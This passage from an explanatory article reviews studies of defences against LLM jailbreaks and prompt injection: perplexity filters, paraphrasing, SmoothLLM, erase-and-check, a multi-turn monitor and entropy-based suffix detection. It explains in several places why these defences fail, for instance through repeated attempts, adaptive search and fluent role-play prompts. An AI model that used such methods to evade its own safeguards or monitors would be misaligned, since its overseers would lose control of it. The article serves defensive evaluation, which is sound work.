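| Beam Search (gibberish) | 84.4% | 75% | 99.4% | 68.75% |
| Actor Critic (readable) | 97.6% | 0% | 98.2% | 0% |
| TAP (readable) | 82.4% | 0% | 87.8% | 0% |

The filter caught most of the gibberish and none of the readable instructions. The readable instructions therefore all had lower perplexity than the least predictable 1% of benign emails, and a threshold low enough to catch them would flag more benign emails.

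In a later test on Gemini 2.0, with the filter again set to flag 1% of benign text, the best TAP instruction succeeded 99.8% of the time. The best Beam Search string succeeded 97.8% of the time, although the filter had caught most such strings in the earlier test.

The two results are compatible because an attacker needs only one string that gets through. If a filter has a 75% chance of catching each gibberish string, independently of the others, an attacker who makes ten has a 94% chance of getting at least one through. A filter with a high detection rate can therefore still fail when attackers can make several attempts.

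Shi and colleagues also ran adaptive attacks, which searched for instructions with the filter in place. The best success rates were 75% for Actor Critic, 68% for Beam Search and 62% for TAP. Beam Search and TAP succeeded less often than when they ignored the filter, perhaps because the defended model gave the search less useful feedback. These lower rates are no reason to trust the filter, because an attacker could use the instructions found without it.

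The same study tested whether readable attacks survive rewording by having another model paraphrase each email before Gemini processed it. On both versions of Gemini 1.5, paraphrasing cut the success rate of the best Actor Critic instruction from about 98% to 1% or less, and that of the best TAP instruction to between 36% and 40%. This shows that some fluent attacks depend on their exact wording.

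Paraphrasing gave much less protection on Gemini 2.0. The best TAP instruction still worked 77% of the time, and 95% when TAP searched with the paraphraser in place. Shi and colleagues note that results on one Gemini version often didn't hold on the next.

A defence that did not read the email did far better on Gemini 2.0. A separate model checked whether Gemini's planned action made sense given the user's request, and even adaptive attacks succeeded at most 3% of the time. This check would be weaker against an attacker who wanted something close to the user's request, such as forwarding emails to a different address.

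### An audit of six defences

*Breaking the Assumptions*, an August 2026 audit by Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, tested the premise on newer models. It used 100 fluent jailbreaks, mostly from more than 40 public sources. The jailbreaks included role-play scenarios and hypothetical questions, and averaged about 400 tokens. None had been adapted to a particular defence.

The team ran them on six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. Llama Guard 3 judged the responses, and three people checked a sample of its verdicts. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in per cent for the five defences tested on single prompts:

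| Model | No defence | Perplexity filter | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-check | Self-denoised smoothing | Semantic smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.1 30B | 56 | 52 | 49 | 43 | 28 | 62.5 |
| Phi-4 14B | 24 | 11 | 38 | 20 | 36 | 32 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0 | 1.2 | 4 | 11 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
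| Mean | 13.3 | 11.5 | 15.2 | 13.2 | 10.7 | 16.0 |

No defence lowered the mean by more than 2.7 points. Four models refused all 100 jailbreaks without a defence, so adding one could only do harm. The evidence about protection therefore comes from Granite and Phi-4. Choosing a model that already refused these public jailbreaks gave more protection against them than adding any of the defences to a weaker model.

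SmoothLLM used ten copies of each prompt and swap noise, which replaced 10% of the characters in each copy at random. Its guarantee assumes k-instability, meaning that a jailbreak fails once k characters have changed. But a role-play scenario usually still makes sense with a tenth of its characters replaced, so this much noise may not be enough to make the jailbreak fail.

Semantic smoothing has a related problem because its rewrites are meant to preserve the prompt's meaning, which is what causes the harm in a fluent jailbreak. Yet it had stopped most of PAIR's fluent attacks on Vicuna when Lin and colleagues compared it with their own defence. The difference may come from the prompts, the models or the set-up, so the audit doesn't show that rewriting fails against every fluent attack.

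In the audit, erase-and-check deleted up to half of each prompt, starting from the end. Its safety filter classified every shortened version of a given prompt the same way, presumably because the scenario ran through the whole text.

However, the audit's count of missed attacks includes 91 jailbreaks among 283 records in which the filter had labelled every version unsafe. The published rule blocks a prompt if any version is labelled unsafe, so erase-and-check should have stopped all 91. If the 13.2% success rate includes them, blocking them would lower it to about 8%.

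The sixth defence monitored conversations in which the attacker spread a harmful request over four messages. It raised an alarm in only 306 of the 2,526 conversations in which the attack succeeded, and in 15% of the rest. Pratap and colleagues count the alarms in the second group as false positives, but that group appears to consist of failed attacks, so the 15% is weak evidence of how often the monitor would interrupt harmless users.

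Apart from this figure, the team deliberately left refusals of harmless prompts out of the audit, so it does not measure how much the defences degrade performance on clean inputs.

### Why the filter's results changed although it never fired

Pratap and colleagues applied the perplexity filter at five thresholds, which gave 3,000 records, and no prompt's perplexity exceeded any threshold. Yet the attack success rate they report with the filter differs from the undefended rate on four of the six models.

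Part of the explanation is a second rule, a "token-ratio heuristic" that removed 803 records, or 27%, although their perplexity was below the threshold. A blocked prompt can't succeed, so this rule could account for the lower rates on Phi-4 and Granite. Pratap and colleagues don't define the heuristic or report how many of the 803 would have been successful jailbreaks. If the heuristic had removed 27% of the successes on each model, the rate would have fallen to about 18% on Phi-4 and 41% on Granite. The reported rates are 11% and 52%, so either the heuristic affected the two models very differently or something else also changed.

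A filter can only block prompts, so it can't have caused Gemma's rate to rise from 0% to 5%, or DeepSeek's smaller rise to 1.2%. The models probably generated new responses for this test and sometimes answered prompts they had previously refused. The judge may also have labelled similar responses differently.

The results for erase-and-check are another sign of this variation. This defence also either blocks a prompt or passes it on unchanged, so it should not make attacks more successful. Yet attacks on DeepSeek succeeded 11% of the time under it, compared with 0% undefended. Unless the audit implemented the defence differently, the success rate can change by 11 points even when a defence neither helps nor harms.

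The audit lists perplexity thresholds of 2, 3, 5, 7 and 10. These can't be ordinary perplexity scores, because most normal text would exceed them, but they may be multiples of a baseline. The zero detections therefore don't come from the usual GPT-2 threshold of 1,000, although that threshold would probably miss fluent prompts too. A heuristic that blocks 27% of fluent attacks might also block many fluent harmless prompts, but the audit didn't test this.

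### Did SmoothLLM make Phi-4 less safe?

The audit's most worrying result is that the success rate of attacks on Phi-4 rose from 24% to 38% under SmoothLLM. Pratap and colleagues attribute the rise to the defence, suggesting that random characters make a prompt look less like the harmful requests Phi-4 learned to refuse, while leaving its meaning clear. If so, more noise should raise the success rate further, but they didn't test this.

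Across all six models, attacks succeeded slightly more often with SmoothLLM (91 of 600) than without it (80 of 600). If the two sets of results were independent, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 36% of the time.

For Phi-4 alone, the corresponding probability is about 3%. That would be fairly strong evidence if Phi-4 with SmoothLLM were the only comparison, but the table contains 30 comparisons with an undefended model. If no defence had any effect, the chance of at least one result this unusual would be roughly one in four even among just the ten comparisons on Phi-4 and Granite. Pratap and colleagues state that they didn't correct for multiple comparisons.

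Their test also doesn't account for the same 100 prompts appearing in both conditions. A paired test would use only the prompts whose outcome changed. If SmoothLLM let through all of the original 24 prompts and 14 new ones, the probability of a difference at least that large arising by chance would be about 0.01%. If it stopped all 24 and let through 38 different ones, the probability would be about 8%. The published totals don't show which case is closer to the truth.

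The majority vote could account for some of the rise even if the noise did nothing. The undefended rate is based on one response per prompt, while SmoothLLM takes a vote over ten. Suppose Phi-4 would answer 32 of the jailbreaks three-quarters of the time and always refuse the rest. With one response per prompt, 24 would succeed on average. But Phi-4 would answer each of the 32 in at least six of ten responses about 92% of the time, so between 29 and 30 would succeed on average under the vote. The remaining difference of eight or nine could easily be due to chance.

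The result is a reason to test SmoothLLM on the model it is meant to protect, but it doesn't show that the noise weakens Phi-4's refusals. Running the undefended model several times on each prompt would have made the comparison much clearer.

Self-denoised smoothing hides 30% of the words in each of seven copies of a prompt, has the model fill them in, and takes a vote. It reduced the attack success rate on Granite from 56% to 28%, a change that would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for 30 comparisons. This fall is twice as large as Phi-4's 14-point rise, which Pratap and colleagues call the largest effect in the single-prompt tests. They argue that filling in the gaps should rebuild a fluent attack. That may have happened on Phi-4, where the rate rose to 36%, but it doesn't explain Granite's improvement.

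### Tracking changes in entropy

Some automated attacks fall between gibberish and human-written scenarios. They add a suffix, as GCG does, but search for one that reads fluently. In May 2026, Alshaalan and Rodrigues proposed using a running total of entropy to catch these attacks.

High entropy helps the attacker because many different tokens would sound plausible, which gives the search more choices. A fluent suffix can therefore consist of fairly probable tokens and still have higher entropy than normal.

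The main test used 1,012 attacks from five automated methods and 1,012 benign prompts for each of six chat models. The benign prompts had about the same range of perplexity as the attacks from three methods that aim for fluency. Alshaalan and Rodrigues measured each detector by the probability that it gives a random attack a higher score than a random benign prompt, where 0.5 is no better than guessing:

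| Detector | Range across six models |
|---|---|
| Perplexity of the whole prompt | 0.46–0.51 |
| Best windowed filter | 0.77–0.91 |
| Running total of entropy | 0.82–0.91 |

Whole-prompt perplexity was useless here by design. Measuring perplexity in windows still helped because even a mostly fluent suffix often contains a few improbable tokens. The running total did better than the best windows on four models, about the same on one and slightly worse on Vicuna-7B.

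Its false positive rate was still high. In the separate test with matched perplexities, it caught 84% of attacks but wrongly flagged 29% of benign prompts. At those rates, if 1% of prompts were attacks, fewer than 3% of the prompts it flagged would be attacks, although it would probably flag fewer prompts in ordinary traffic.

The entropy detector lost its advantage over windowed filters when the attack was unfamiliar. Alshaalan and Rodrigues set the threshold without examples of one type of attack, then tested the detector on that type. Its average F1 score was between 0.45 and 0.49, compared with 0.47 to 0.51 for the best windowed filters.

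These scores are far below the 0.77 to 0.85 in the main test, and much of the drop comes from the mix of prompts. Each test combined 100 to 312 examples of one type of attack with all 1,012 benign prompts. A detector that caught 84% of 200 attacks and flagged 22% of the benign prompts would have an F1 of about 0.57. The actual scores are lower still, which suggests that a threshold chosen for known attacks works less well on new ones.

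The detector also relies on the attack being a suffix added to an ordinary request. A role-play scenario written by a person may have no clear boundary between request and attack, and the study didn't include any such scenarios. Alshaalan and Rodrigues acknowledge that attackers might learn to design suffixes that keep entropy steady.

### Attacks on a model's stated confidence

An attacker may want to change how certain a model sounds. Some applications have the model give a confidence score with each answer, such as "80%", so that people can check the doubtful ones. In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) reduced average confidence by up to 30% using typos, word changes and added text, which often also changed the answers. They conclude that common defences are "largely ineffective or counterproductive" against these attacks.

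Filters and smoothing would plausibly struggle against fluent attacks. A well-chosen synonym may barely raise a question's perplexity, and one or two typos can easily stay below a threshold set high enough to allow ordinary users' mistakes. SmoothLLM would add random errors to a question whose answer and confidence score may already be sensitive to spelling.

Random errors may do less harm than ones chosen to lower confidence, though. When Obadinma and Zhu used film-review sentences that an existing benchmark had altered to cause wrong answers, accuracy dropped but confidence fell by at most 5%. In such cases, users couldn't rely on a low confidence score to tell them that an attack or a defence had damaged the question.
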